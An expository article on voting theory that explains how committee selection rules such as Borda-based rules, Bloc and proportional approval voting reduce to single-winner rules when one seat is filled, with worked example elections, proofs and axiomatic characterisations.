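# Borda, Approval and Proportional Approval Voting as Committee Selection Functions, and the Single-Winner Rules They Induce

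## Ballots, scoring vectors and committees

Voting theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn ballots into a collective decision. Its classical results mostly concern elections with a single winner, such as a president or a meeting date. A younger and less settled branch studies elections that fill several seats at once, such as those for a parliament or a shortlist. A rule that can fill any number of seats can also fill just one, so every such committee rule induces a single-winner rule. An exercise in Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) asks which single-winner rules result from committee rules based on Borda's points, on approval of each voter's top few candidates, and on proportional approval voting (PAV), in which each additional committee member a voter approves of adds less to that voter's score than the one before. Committee rules that pick the same single winner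 can still fill five seats with quite different people.

### Voters, candidates and ballots

An election has a finite set of candidates, m of them, and a finite list of voters, n of them. A ranked ballot, or ranking, lists every candidate from best to worst, without ties or gaps. The ballots of all the voters together make up a profile. Take 13 voters and five candidates, a, b, x, y and z, with this profile:

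| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | a > x > b > y > z |
| 3 | b > x > y > z > a |
| 2 | a > y > b > x > z |
| 3 | b > z > x > y > a |

We call this small profile the running election, and it is debatable who should win it. Seven of the 13 voters rank a first and b third, and the other six rank b first and a last, so no voter places b in the bottom two. Candidate x is never ranked first or last.

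On an approval ballot, the voter names a set of acceptable candidates, of any size, without ranking them. With five candidates there are 120 possible rankings but only 32 possible approval ballots, counting the empty one and the one that approves everybody. Neither kind of ballot contains all the information in the other. A voter who ranks a > x > b > y > z might approve a alone, or a and x, or the first three, and the ranking doesn't show which. An approval ballot for a and x doesn't show which of the two the voter prefers. *Multiwinner Voting* (Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues, 2017) prints six voters' rankings and approval ballots side by side to show how they relate; one voter approves three candidates, while another approves only the favourite.

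The case for approval ballots is largely practical. In *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, Lackner and Skowron (2020) point out that approval ballots require much less mental effort than a full ranking, and that scientific societies and participatory budgeting schemes (in which residents vote on how to spend a municipal budget) often use them. They also list drawbacks. A voter who leaves a candidate unmarked may be indifferent or may strongly object, and the count treats both cases alike. Voters also cannot indicate that two candidates would work well together or should never sit on the same committee. Rankings of individual candidates cannot express such preferences about combinations either.

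### Rules for one winner and rules for committees

A social choice function takes all the ballots and returns at least one winning candidate, and more than one only if there is a tie. Grossi defines it for rankings. Brams and Fishburn (2002), in *Voting Procedures*, define it for ballots of any kind, including approval ballots, and this wider definition is more useful for comparing ranking rules with approval rules. Some authors use the term more narrowly. In *Manipulability of consular election rules* (2016), a "function" always returns exactly one candidate, and a rule that allows ties is a "correspondence".

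A committee selection function takes all the ballots and a number k, and returns a committee of exactly k candidates, or several such committees if there is a tie. If k is three, the function must fill three seats, even when the voters like only two of the candidates. It is also called a multiwinner rule or a committee selection rule, and the three names are interchangeable for most purposes.

When committees tie, a rule returns the set of all tied committees. Suppose a rule fills three seats in the running election by counting only first places. Candidate a has seven, b has six, and x, y and z have none. Any of the last three could take the third seat, so the rule returns three tied committees, {a, b, x}, {a, b, y} and {a, b, z}, rather than one committee of five. In practice somebody has to break the tie, by lot or by a fixed order. Faliszewski and colleagues mostly leave ties unbroken,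 for simplicity, and much of the theoretical literature does the same.

Voters express opinions about individual candidates. Grossi considers having them rank every possible committee instead, which would avoid the need for a separate theory of committees, but sets this aside because the ballots become far too long. Two seats and five candidates give ten possible committees, but five seats and 20 candidates give 15,504. Because voters judge only individuals, whoever designs the rule must decide how a voter's opinions of the individuals add up to an opinion of the committee. For example, they must decide whether a voter with two well-liked members is twice as well served as a voter with one. Committee rules differ mainly in how they answer such questions, which do not arise when there is only one seat.

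### Scoring vectors

Many rules for rankings work by awarding points for places. A scoring vector is a list of points, never increasing, that a ranked ballot gives to its first, second, ..., last candidate. Write it as (w₁, w₂, ..., wₘ), with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ ... ≥ wₘ. If voter i puts candidate c in position posᵢ(c), the candidate's total is

score(c) = the sum, over all voters i, of w at position posᵢ(c),

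and the highest total wins. The first entry should be strictly larger than the last. Otherwise all the entries are equal and every candidate ties in every election.

The vector (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for any lower place. It produces the following results in the running election.

| Candidate | First places | Second places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
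| a | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| b | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| x | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| z | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| y | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each of the 13 ballots contributes three points, so the totals add up to 39. Candidate a wins. Candidate b gets no points for its seven third places under this vector, and a vector that gave points for third place could reverse the result.

The Borda vector does give points for them. For m candidates it is (m−1, m−2, ..., 0), so with five candidates it is (4, 3, 2, 1, 0). Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower. In the running election, b scores 38 points and a scores 28. The vector is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and engineer, although Grossi notes that Nicholas of Cusa described the method three centuries earlier.

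The ℓ-approval vector consists of ℓ ones followed by m−ℓ zeros, so each voter gives one point to each of their top ℓ candidates and none to the rest. When ℓ = 1, this is plurality, and the candidate with the most first places wins. When ℓ = m−1, it is the veto rule. Each voter then gives a point to every candidate except the one they rank last, so the candidate with the fewest last places wins. When ℓ = m, every candidate gets a point from every voter, so all candidates tie.

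Grossi's general definition uses k for the number of approved positions and also for the number of seats, as many papers do. These numbers can differ, so it is safer to use ℓ for approved positions and k for seats. An ℓ-approval vector is also easy to confuse with an approval ballot. The vector applies to rankings and credits the same number of candidates on every ballot, whereas voters with approval ballots decide how many candidates to name.

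Only the relative sizes of the differences in points between consecutive places affect the order of the candidates. *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules* (Boratyn and Stolicki, 2026) divides the Borda vector by m−1 so that it runs from 1 down to 0, which for five candidates gives (1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0). This shrinks every total by the same factor, so the order stays the same. Adding a constant to every entry also preserves the order, because it raises all the totals by the same amount.

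Grossi treats each Formula 1 race as a voter who ranks the drivers, and the sport has changed its scoring vector more than once. From 1961 to 1990 it awarded 9, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the first six finishers, and in 1991 it raised a win to 10. From 2003 to 2008 it awarded 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the first eight. A second place was worth 60 per cent of a win in 2002 and 80 per cent a year later. The change favours consistent drivers over those who win often but otherwise finish poorly. Mathematics alone cannot determine the right percentage, because it depends on what sort of champion people want.

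### The Condorcet winner

Another way to use a ranking is to compare candidates two at a time. A Condorcet winner is a candidate whom a majority of voters prefers to each other candidate in turn. In the running election, a is the Condorcet winner because seven of the 13 voters rank it first. It beats each of b, x, y and z by 7 to 6. Candidate b loses to a but beats x by 8 to 5, y by 11 to 2 and z by 13 to 0.

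A candidate with a majority of first places is always the Condorcet winner, but a Condorcet winner need not have a majority of first places, or even the most. Grossi retells a case from ancient Rome in which the Senate had to decide what to do with the freedmen of a consul who had died in unclear circumstances. Pliny, who was presiding, wanted to acquit them, while other senators proposed banishment or death. Banishment was the Condorcet winner because majorities preferred it to each alternative, but acquittal had the most first places, so Pliny called for a plurality vote.

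Some elections have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank three candidates p > q > r, q > r > p and r > p > q. Two of the three prefer p to q, two prefer q to r, and two prefer r to p, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Even when a Condorcet winner exists, it is disputed whether that candidate ought to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the dispute to Borda and Condorcet. The running election shows why the dispute is hard to settle, since candidate a beats every other candidate by a majority of one voter, but nearly half of the electorate ranks a last.

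### Why elect a committee

The broad goal of an election for one seat varies little between settings. It is to find a candidate whom as many people as possible judge as highly as possible. Committees serve more varied purposes, which Faliszewski and colleagues sort into three main types.

The first is individual merit, which they call excellence. Referees drawing up a shortlist want the strongest candidates, each judged separately. If two applicants are nearly identical, either both or neither should get an interview, except in borderline cases.

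Diversity calls for the opposite treatment of near-duplicates. A city that builds one fire station should perhaps put it in the centre, where the average driving time is shortest, but a city that builds five should not put them all there. Similarly, an online shop wants every visitor to find something appealing on its homepage, and a second product much like the first helps few of them.

Under proportional representation, the usual aim for a parliament, each of the k members should represent roughly n/k voters, whether those voters live in one district or merely think alike. Holding k separate single-winner elections does not guarantee this. In an example from Faliszewski and colleagues, 51 per cent of the voters in every district hold one view and 49 per cent hold the opposing one. Every district elects a supporter of the majority view, so almost half the population has no representative.

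Lackner and Skowron have an example in which the three aims lead to three different committees. There are 100 voters with approval ballots and three seats. Label the candidates p, q, r, s and t. Of the voters, 66 approve p, q and r, another 33 approve only s, and one approves only t. Dong, Bullinger and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Interlacing Committees*, measure excellence by the total number of approvals that the members receive, and diversity by the number of voters who approve at least one member. Applied to three possible committees, these measures give:

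| Committee | Total approvals | Voters with at least one approved member |
|---|---|---|
| {p, q, r} | 198 | 66 |
| {p, q, s} | 165 | 99 |
| {p, s, t} | 100 | 100 |

The first committee is best on merit but leaves 34 voters without a representative. The last represents everyone, but it gives one voter as many seats as a group of 66, which is hard to call fair. The middle committee is proportional because about two thirds of the voters get two of the three seats and a third get the other. The table has no column for proportionality because theorists usually express it as a condition that a committee either meets or fails, and there are several competing versions.

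Dong and colleagues add another aim, that a committee should connect voters who might otherwise fall into separate camps. They describe four voters and two possible committees, both of which give every voter exactly two approved members. One committee divides the voters into two pairs with no approved member in common, while the other links all four. The familiar committee rules do not distinguish between them. Pursuing the new aim limits how well a rule can meet the others. If a rule always achieves a fraction α of the greatest possible number of voter pairs who share an approved member, and a fraction β of the greatest possible approval total, then α + β cannot exceed 1. Dong and colleagues prove the same bound when diversity or proportionality replaces merit.

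Matching rules to aims involves some judgement. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) places Borda under individual excellence and PAV under proportionality, but it puts some other rules under two headings and describes the whole classification as subjective. *Committee Scoring Rules* (Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues, 2018) gives two political examples. Puerto Rico's parliamentary elections give each voter a single vote and seat the candidates with the most votes, and in many local elections voters name as many favourites as there are seats. National elections rarely use full rankings to fill several seats, and Boratyn and Stolicki conclude that almost nothing is known about the political effects of most of the rules theorists study.

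In the example with 100 voters, all the disagreement comes from the second and third seats. With only one seat, a candidate's total approvals equal the number of voters who approve at least one member (66 for p, q or r), so the two columns of the table become identical.

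## What a committee rule becomes when one seat is filled

Grossi's exercise has a general answer for the large family of committee rules that score a committee by its members' ranks on each ballot. With one seat, each reduces to a rule defined by a scoring vector. Most rules for approval ballots reduce to approval voting, with some odd exceptions.

### The position of a committee

A scoring vector gives points to a single rank, but a committee takes up several ranks on each ballot. Its position on a ballot is the list of its members' ranks, sorted from best to worst. In the running election, the committees {a, b} and {b, x} have these positions:

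| Number of voters | Ranking | Position of {a, b} | Position of {b, x} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a > x > b > y > z | (1, 3) | (2, 3) |
| 3 | b > x > y > z > a | (1, 5) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | a > y > b > x > z | (1, 3) | (3, 4) |
| 3 | b > z > x > y > a | (1, 5) | (1, 3) |

Position (i₁, ..., iₖ) dominates position (j₁, ..., jₖ) if i₁ ≤ j₁, i₂ ≤ j₂, ..., iₖ ≤ jₖ. So (1, 3) dominates both (2, 3) and (1, 5), but neither of these dominates the other. For the three voters who rank b > x > y > z > a, the committee {a, b} contains their first and last choices, while {x, y} contains their second and third. Dominance does not determine which committee serves them better, and committee rules differ on this.

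A committee scoring function for m candidates and k seats gives points to every possible position. The only restriction is that a position gets at least as many points as any position it dominates. A committee's score is the sum of its points over all voters, and the committee with the highest score wins. Faliszewski and colleagues define a committee scoring rule as a family of these functions, one for each combination of m and k.

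Most of the well-known examples have a simpler, weighted form. Take a scoring vector w and a weight vector (λ₁, ..., λₖ), and let a voter's points for the committee be

λ₁ × w(i₁) + λ₂ × w(i₂) + ... + λₖ × w(iₖ).

The weight λ₁ applies to the voter's best committee member, λ₂ to the second best, and so on. Each voter's ranking determines the order, so b can be the best member for one voter and the worst for another. This weighting scheme is called an ordered weighted average (OWA).

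The choice of weights matters a good deal. With Borda points and two seats, the running election gives:

| Weights | Score of {a, b} | Score of {b, x} |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 66 | 70 |
| (1, 1/2) | 59 | 56.5 |
| (1, 0) | 52 | 43 |

With equal weights, {b, x} scores highest because b and x have the highest Borda totals. If only each voter's favourite member counts, {a, b} gets the largest possible score, because every voter ranks either a or b first. In each row, the higher of these two committees' scores is also the highest among all ten pairs.

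Some committee scoring functions do not fit the weighted form. Faliszewski and colleagues imagine a T-shirt shop that wants as many happy customers as possible. A customer is happy if the display includes one design from their top 1 per cent or two from their top 10 per cent. The second-best design on display makes no difference to a customer already happy with the best one, but it can determine whether another customer is happy. They point out that no sum over the separate members can reproduce some rules of this kind.

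### The proof for one seat

Now set k = 1. The committee {c} has one member, so its position on voter i's ballot is just the rank posᵢ(c). One rank dominates another if it is at least as high on the ballot. A committee scoring function for one seat is therefore a list of m numbers, one for each rank, with

f(1) ≥ f(2) ≥ ... ≥ f(m).

The values of f at each position form a scoring vector, unless they are all equal, in which case every candidate ties. The score of {c} is the sum of f(posᵢ(c)) over all voters i, which is also c's total score under that vector. The winning one-member committees are therefore those whose member wins under that vector, including any ties.

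Conversely, any scoring vector yields a committee scoring rule that elects the k candidates with the highest totals, and this rule induces the same vector.

With one seat, the weighted form gives a candidate λ₁ × w(i) points for rank i. A positive λ₁ multiplies every candidate's total by the same amount, so it cannot change their order. The other weights are unused because the committee has only one member. In the running election, b therefore wins the seat under all three rows of the table above, with 38 Borda points.

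The proof also covers the T-shirt shop when it can display only one of 500 designs. The condition about two designs then never applies, and the shop should pick the design that the most customers place in their top five, which is the 5-approval rule.

The scoring vector and the weights must be those that the rule uses for k = 1, because either may change with k. The Perfectionist rule, for example, gives a committee one point for each voter whose top k candidates are exactly its k members. For k = 3, it applies the weights (0, 0, 1) to the 3-approval vector. For k = 1, it applies the single weight 1 to the 1-approval vector, so the induced rule is plurality. Using the first weight from the three-seat case would wrongly make all candidates tie.

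### When two vectors give the same rule

Two scoring vectors for the same number of candidates induce the same rule exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, since such a change preserves the order of the candidates. For example, (5, 3, 1) is twice (2, 1, 0) plus 1, so it induces the same rule as (2, 1, 0), the Borda vector for three candidates.

The other direction requires an election that separates any two vectors not related in this way. Compare (2, 1, 0) with (3, 1, 0). The Borda vector has equal steps between places, while (3, 1, 0) has a first step twice as large as the second. Seven voters are enough to make the difference count:

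| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | p > q > r |
| 1 | q > p > r |
| 3 | r > q > p |

Under Borda, q wins with 8 points to 7 for p and 6 for r. Under (3, 1, 0), p wins with 10 points, and q and r have 9 each.

The general construction works the same way. If the two vectors still differ after being rescaled to run from 1 to 0, one step is larger in the first vector and another is larger in the second. Some ballots place p just ahead of q across one of these steps, and others place q just ahead of p across the other. In the right proportions, these ballots put p ahead under one vector and q ahead under the other. Extra ballots that treat p and q alike then raise both above the remaining candidates.

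Faliszewski and colleagues prove the corresponding result for committees of any size, where the last step is harder. It needs an election in which two given committees tie and beat all the others, which is not always possible. If {p, q} and {r, s} both win under Bloc, for example, all four candidates have the same score, so every other pair of them also wins. It is possible when the two committees differ in only one member, and that is enough for the proof. With one seat, any two committees differ in only one member, so the problem never arises.

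With two candidates, every non-constant scoring vector is equivalent to (1, 0), which gives majority rule. Borda, plurality and veto are different rules when there are three or more candidates.

### The rules and what they induce

The table applies the reduction to the main committee rules. Its last column gives the winner of the running election when there is one seat.

| Committee rule | Points for a member | Weights | Induced rule | Winner |
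|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | Borda | 1, 1, 1, ... | Borda | b |
| Borda Chamberlin–Courant | Borda | 1, 0, 0, ... | Borda | b |
| Harmonic Borda | Borda | 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... | Borda | b |
| SNTV | 1-approval | 1, 1, 1, ... | plurality | a |
| Bloc | k-approval | 1, 1, 1, ... | plurality | a |
| Top-ℓ PAV | ℓ-approval | 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... | ℓ-approval | x if ℓ = 2, b if ℓ = 3 |
| PAV on approval ballots | 1 if approved, otherwise 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... | approval voting | depends on the ballots |
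| Single transferable vote (STV) | none | none | instant-runoff voting | a |

The single-winner rule that top-ℓ PAV induces depends on whether ℓ, the number of places counted on each ballot, changes with k, the number of seats. Bloc counts each voter's top k places, so with one seat it counts only first places, and a wins. Top-2 PAV with a fixed ℓ still counts the top two places when there is one seat, and x wins because eight voters rank it in their top two. If ℓ instead equals k, top-ℓ PAV induces plurality, as Bloc does. The answer to the part of Grossi's exercise about approval of each voter's top few candidates is therefore plurality if the number of approved places shrinks with the number of seats, and ℓ-approval if it stays fixed.

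STV is not a committee scoring rule, so the proof does not apply to it, but we can work out its one-seat case directly. In a common version, the quota is n/(k+1) rounded down, plus one. A candidate with that many first places takes a seat, and any surplus votes pass to the next choices on those ballots. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest first places is eliminated, and those ballots also pass to their next choices. With one seat, the quota is a strict majority and the rule is instant-runoff voting. In the running election, the quota is seven, and candidate a meets it in the first count.

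### Approval ballots and three exceptions

Under PAV, a voter who approves j members of a committee contributes 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/j points to the committee's score. With one seat, j is 0 or 1, so each voter contributes zero or one point, and the score is the number of voters who approve the candidate.

Proportional Approval Voting is one of many Thiele methods that become approval voting when one seat is filled. A Thiele method gives a committee w(j) points for each voter who approves j of its members, where w never decreases and w(0) = 0. With one seat, a candidate's score is w(1) times the number of approvals, so every Thiele method with w(1) above zero induces approval voting. These methods include the rule that seats the k most approved candidates, where w(j) = j, and the approval version of Chamberlin–Courant, where w(j) = 1 for every positive j.

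Monroe's rule and Phragmén's sequential rule are built on different ideas, but they also reduce to Approval Voting when one seat is filled. Monroe's rule assigns each committee member an equal share of the voters and counts those who approve their assigned member. A single member represents every voter, so the count is the member's number of approvals. In Phragmén's sequential rule, voters accumulate money at a constant rate of 1, and a candidate wins a seat as soon as their supporters can pay a price of 1. A candidate with s supporters reaches that price at time 1/s, so the candidate with the most approvals wins the first seat.

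Lackner and Skowron call a rule non-standard if it does not become approval voting when k = 1, and they discuss three examples.

Satisfaction approval voting gives each voter one point and splits it equally among the candidates on the ballot. Suppose three voters approve p, q and r, and two voters approve only s. Then p, q and r each receive a third of a point from three voters, for a total of 1, while s receives 2. The rule elects s, although each of the other candidates has more approvals. Adding a name to a ballot reduces the points given to the names already on it, so a voter who mainly wants p to win has a reason to approve p alone, and if every voter approves only their favorite, the rule becomes plurality voting.

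Minimax approval voting treats a ballot as an exact description of the committee the voter wants. The distance between a ballot and a committee is the number of candidates who appear in one but not the other, and the rule picks the committee whose largest distance from any ballot is smallest. Suppose four voters approve only p, and one approves q, r and s. The committee {p} matches four ballots exactly but is at distance 4 from the fifth. The committees {q}, {r} and {s} are each at distance 2 from every ballot. The rule therefore rejects p, whom 80 per cent of the voters approve, and the other three candidates tie.

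Lackner and Skowron point out a worse case. If 99 voters approve only p, and one approves p, q and r, all three candidates tie, even though every voter approves p. Comparing the second-largest distances when the largest are equal, and so on down the list, would fix this. Adding the distances instead of taking the largest would turn the rule back into ordinary approval voting.

Reverse sequential PAV keeps the PAV score but computes the result backwards. It starts with all the candidates on the committee and repeatedly removes the one whose departure costs the fewest points, until k remain. An example from Lackner and Skowron, with the candidates renamed, has eight voters:

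| Number of voters | Approved candidates |
|---|---|
| 1 | p, q |
| 1 | p, q, r |
| 1 | p, q, s |
| 2 | p, r, s |
| 1 | q |
| 1 | r |
| 1 | s |

Candidate p has five approvals and the others have four each, but all of p's supporters also approve another candidate. Removing p from the full committee lowers the PAV score by 1/2 for the first voter and 1/3 for each of the next four, or 11/6 in total. Removing r or s lowers it by 2, and removing q lowers it by 13/6. So p is removed first, and a candidate with fewer approvals wins the seat. The ordinary sequential version of PAV starts with an empty committee and adds members one at a time, so its first choice is always the most approved candidate.

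These exceptions do not all have the same cause. Satisfaction approval voting and minimax approval voting score committees differently from PAV. Reverse sequential PAV uses the same scores as PAV, and differs from approval voting only because it evaluates p as part of a four-member committee, although the election fills one seat.

### Many committee rules for each single-winner rule

A committee rule cannot be recovered from the single-winner rule it induces at k = 1. In the running election, k-Borda and Borda Chamberlin–Courant both elect b when there is one seat, but with two seats k-Borda elects b and x, while Chamberlin–Courant elects a and b.

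The formal definition allows much stranger combinations, because a committee scoring rule has a separate function for each k and nothing in the definition connects these functions. A rule could use Borda for one seat and top-3 PAV for two or more and still be a committee scoring rule. Requiring a rule to treat elections of different sizes alike takes additional axioms that link different values of k.

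Different committee rules can become the same single-winner rule, so the common habit of calling one of them "the" extension of that rule is misleading. Gassi and Steffen (2024), in *Multi-winner rules analogous to the Plurality rule*, compare Bloc with the Perfectionist rule, both of which become plurality when one seat is filled. In their example, five voters' top two candidates, in order, are pq, qr, rq, ps and pt. For two seats, Bloc elects {p, q} because p and q each appear three times. The Perfectionist rule elects {q, r}, the only pair that two voters share as their top two. It leaves out p, whom three of the five voters rank first and who would win a single seat under either rule.

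Gassi and Steffen argue that agreement at k = 1 is too weak a test. They propose to take the axioms that characterise plurality, restate them for committees, and see which rules satisfy the restated versions. One of the axioms, efficiency, becomes the condition that a candidate cannot be on a winning committee if every voter prefers the same k other candidates to them. SNTV, the most obvious committee version of plurality, fails this condition. If all voters rank p > q > r and there are two seats, neither q nor r has any first places, so {p, r} ties with {p, q}.

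That complaint seems reasonable, although a sensible tie-breaking rule could resolve the tie it concerns. The larger difficulty is that the method does not single out one rule either. After adding a continuity axiom, Gassi and Steffen are left with a class of rules that compare committees by how many members each voter ranks in the top k. Bloc and the Perfectionist rule both belong to this class, so in their own example the restated axioms permit either {p, q} or {q, r}.

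### Axioms for scoring rules

H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that a single-winner rule for rankings is a scoring rule if and only if it is symmetric, consistent and continuous. His theorem characterises scoring rules by their behaviour rather than by the formulas listed so far. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2018) summarises the theorem and proves a counterpart for committees.

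Symmetry means that the names of the voters and candidates make no difference. Consistency means that if two separate groups of voters have at least one winner in common, the winners in the combined electorate are exactly the candidates who win in both groups. Scoring rules are consistent because a candidate's total in the combined electorate is the sum of their totals in the two groups.

Instant-runoff voting fails this test, so no scoring vector can reproduce it. Suppose that in one group of 13 voters, four rank p first, six rank q first and three rank r > p > q. Candidate r drops out, and p beats q by 7 to 6. In a second group of 13, four rank p first, six rank r first and three rank q > p > r, so q drops out and p beats r by 7 to 6. When the groups vote together, p has eight first places and the others have nine each, so p drops out first.

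Continuity requires that a large enough group can always outvote a fixed smaller one. It excludes rules that give one consideration absolute priority over another, such as plurality with ties broken by Borda totals. Suppose two voters have the rankings p > r > q and q > p > r. Then p and q tie on first places, and p wins on Borda points. If a third voter ranks q first, q wins. With a million copies of each of the original two voters, p is a million Borda points ahead of q among them, but the third voter's first place still decides the election for q. This rule is symmetric and consistent, so the theorem would be false without continuity.

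Young's definition of a scoring rule does not require the points to decrease down the ballot. The vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which gives a point only to the candidate ranked last, therefore counts as a scoring rule for five candidates. In the running example, it elects z, who has the most last places, even though all 13 voters rank b above z.

Skowron and colleagues exclude such rules with an axiom they call committee dominance. If one committee's position dominates another's on every ballot, the rule must rank the first committee at least as high as the second. They prove that a rule satisfies this axiom and committee versions of Young's three conditions if and only if it is a committee scoring rule. The theorem applies to rules that rank all committees of a given size, and choosing the top-ranked committees turns such a rule into a committee selection function.

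At k = 1, committee dominance requires only that if every voter ranks c above d, then d does not finish above c. This is a weak version of the Pareto principle, just strong enough to ensure that points never increase from one place to the next. It still allows c and d to tie, which often happens under plurality because it ignores everything below first place.

The committee theorem was much harder to prove than its similarity to Young's theorem suggests. Young's proof relies on being able to turn any pair of candidates into any other pair by renaming the candidates. This does not work for pairs of committees, because two committees may have no members in common while two others share all but one. Skowron and colleagues developed a different technique for comparing committees, and they use Young's theorem as the base case of an induction.

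Lackner and Skowron report a similar theorem for approval ballots, in which the points a voter gives a committee may depend on both the number of approved members and the length of the ballot. When such a rule fills one seat, each ballot adds the same amount to every candidate it names, but that amount can depend on how many candidates are named. If the amount is the same for all ballots, the rule is approval voting. Satisfaction approval voting instead adds 1/s to each candidate on a ballot with s names, so it satisfies all the theorem's axioms but does not induce approval voting. The other two exceptions, minimax approval voting and reverse sequential PAV, fail consistency.

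### The Condorcet principle

In the running election, a is the Condorcet winner, but Borda elects b. This is a problem for scoring vectors in general, and no choice of points avoids it. Consider 11 voters and three candidates:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | p > q > r |
| 2 | q > p > r |
| 3 | q > r > p |
| 2 | r > p > q |

Candidate p beats q by 6 to 5 and r by 6 to 5, so p is the Condorcet winner. With the vector (w₁, w₂, w₃), the totals of the two leading candidates are:

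- p: 4w₁ + 4w₂ + 3w₃
- q: 5w₁ + 4w₂ + 2w₃

The Condorcet winner loses to q under every scoring vector, because q's score is higher by w₁ − w₃, which is always positive.

With more than three candidates, the additional ones can go below p, q and r on every ballot. The difference is still w₁ − w₃, which is positive whenever a first place is worth more than a second. If first and second places are worth the same, suppose six voters rank p first and q second, and five rank q first and p last. All 11 voters give q the maximum score, but only six give it to p, the Condorcet winner.

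A committee rule that induces a scoring rule for rankings therefore cannot extend the Condorcet principle. Whatever the principle requires of larger committees, with one seat it requires electing the Condorcet winner when there is one, which scoring rules do not always do. This applies to k-Borda, Chamberlin–Courant, SNTV, Bloc and top-ℓ PAV, and changing their weights for larger committees would not help.

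The result does not carry over to approval ballots if each voter's only preference is for approved candidates over the rest. In that case, p beats q head to head when more voters approve p but not q than approve q but not p, which happens exactly when p has more approvals in total. A Condorcet winner in this sense therefore always wins under approval voting.

A committee rule that uses rankings can satisfy the Condorcet principle only if the single-winner rule it induces is not a scoring rule. One such single-winner rule is the Simpson rule, which scores each candidate by the number of voters who prefer them to their rival in their worst head-to-head contest. A Condorcet winner scores more than half of the electorate, and every other candidate scores less. Bubboloni, Diss and Gori (2018), in *Extensions of the Simpson voting rule to the committee selection setting*, study two committee rules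 that both become the Simpson rule at k = 1. One seats the k candidates with the highest Simpson scores. The other scores each committee as a whole, by the smallest number of voters who prefer any one member to any one non-member.

Their example shows how the two can differ. It has nine voters and, with the candidates renamed, Simpson scores of 5 for p, 4 for s, and 2 each for q and r. Seating the two highest scorers gives {p, s}. The rule that scores committees elects {p, q} because, for any member and any outsider, at least five voters prefer the member. For {p, s}, that minimum is four. Candidate q has a low individual score only because it loses to p by 7 to 2, which hardly seems a reason to keep q off a committee that includes p.

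The pair {p, q} is a Condorcet set, a committee in which a majority prefers each member to each non-member. Bubboloni and colleagues show that the rule that scores committees always elects such a set when one exists, and that seating the highest individual scorers does not always do so. However, seating the highest individual scorers always includes a Condorcet winner when there is one, while the rule that scores committees can leave that candidate out when no Condorcet set of the required size exists.

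Even the Condorcet principle has more than one extension to committees. A committee is locally stable if no outsider has too many voters who prefer them to every member, where "too many" means more than n/(k+1), rounded down. With one seat and an odd number of voters, only a Condorcet winner meets this condition, so local stability and the Condorcet set amount to the same requirement. With two seats they can conflict, as in this seven-voter election from Bubboloni and colleagues, again with the candidates renamed:

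| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | p > r > s > q |
| 2 | q > r > s > p |
| 1 | r > s > p > q |
| 1 | r > s > q > p |

For one seat, r is the Condorcet winner and satisfies both requirements. For two seats, the only Condorcet set is {r, s}, which is not locally stable because three voters prefer p to both r and s, and local stability allows at most two. The locally stable pairs are {p, q} and {p, r}. Therefore, no committee rule can always elect a Condorcet set when one exists and a locally stable committee when one exists.

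## The Borda vector

In the running election, the Borda vector gives b 38 points, x 32, a 28, y 20 and z 12. Candidate b therefore wins when there is one seat, although seven of the 13 voters rank a first. With two seats, k-Borda elects {b, x}, and a is elected only when there are at least three seats.

### Borda points as pairwise votes

A candidate gets one Borda point for every rival ranked lower on a ballot, so each point is also a vote that the candidate would receive in a head-to-head contest. Adding these votes rival by rival instead of ballot by ballot gives an identity:

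Borda total of c = the sum, over all rivals d, of the number of voters who prefer c to d.

Each row below shows how many voters prefer a candidate to each rival.

| Candidate | over a | over b | over x | over y | over z | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| b | 6 | – | 8 | 11 | 13 | 38 |
| x | 6 | 5 | – | 11 | 10 | 32 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 2 | – | 10 | 20 |
| z | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | – | 12 |

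For b, the sum is 6 + 8 + 11 + 13 = 38.

Borda derived the identity in a memoir printed in 1781. *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System* (De Grazia, 1953) provides an English translation. The memoir proposes two ways to vote, by ranking all the candidates or by holding a separate election for each pair. Borda shows that they give the same result and recommends ranking, because the number of pairs soon becomes unmanageable. His example has 21 voters. With the candidates renamed, one ranks p > q > r, seven rank p > r > q, seven rank q > r > p and six rank r > q > p. Candidate p has the most first places (eight) but loses to each of the others by 13 to 8. The Borda totals are 26 for r, 21 for q and 16 for p, the reverse of the order by first places. Borda compares q and r to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a weaker third.

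The identity shows that Borda rewards a high average share of the vote across all head-to-head contests. In the running election, b averages 73 per cent and a averages 54 per cent, so Borda ranks b above a. The Condorcet principle favours a because it counts only who wins each contest and ignores the margin.

The rule can therefore elect a candidate whom no voter ranks first. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, describes a candidate whom every voter ranks second, while the voters divide evenly over the order of the others. If there are four others, the candidate ranked second beats each of them by 75 per cent to 25 and wins under Borda, but gets no votes under plurality.

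Borda never elects a Condorcet loser, which is a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest, as z does in the running election. The m candidates' totals average n(m−1)/2, since each contest divides n votes between two candidates. A candidate who gets less than n/2 in each of m−1 contests finishes below that average, so another candidate finishes above it. In the running election the average is 26, and z has 12. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner finishes above the average, but not necessarily first.

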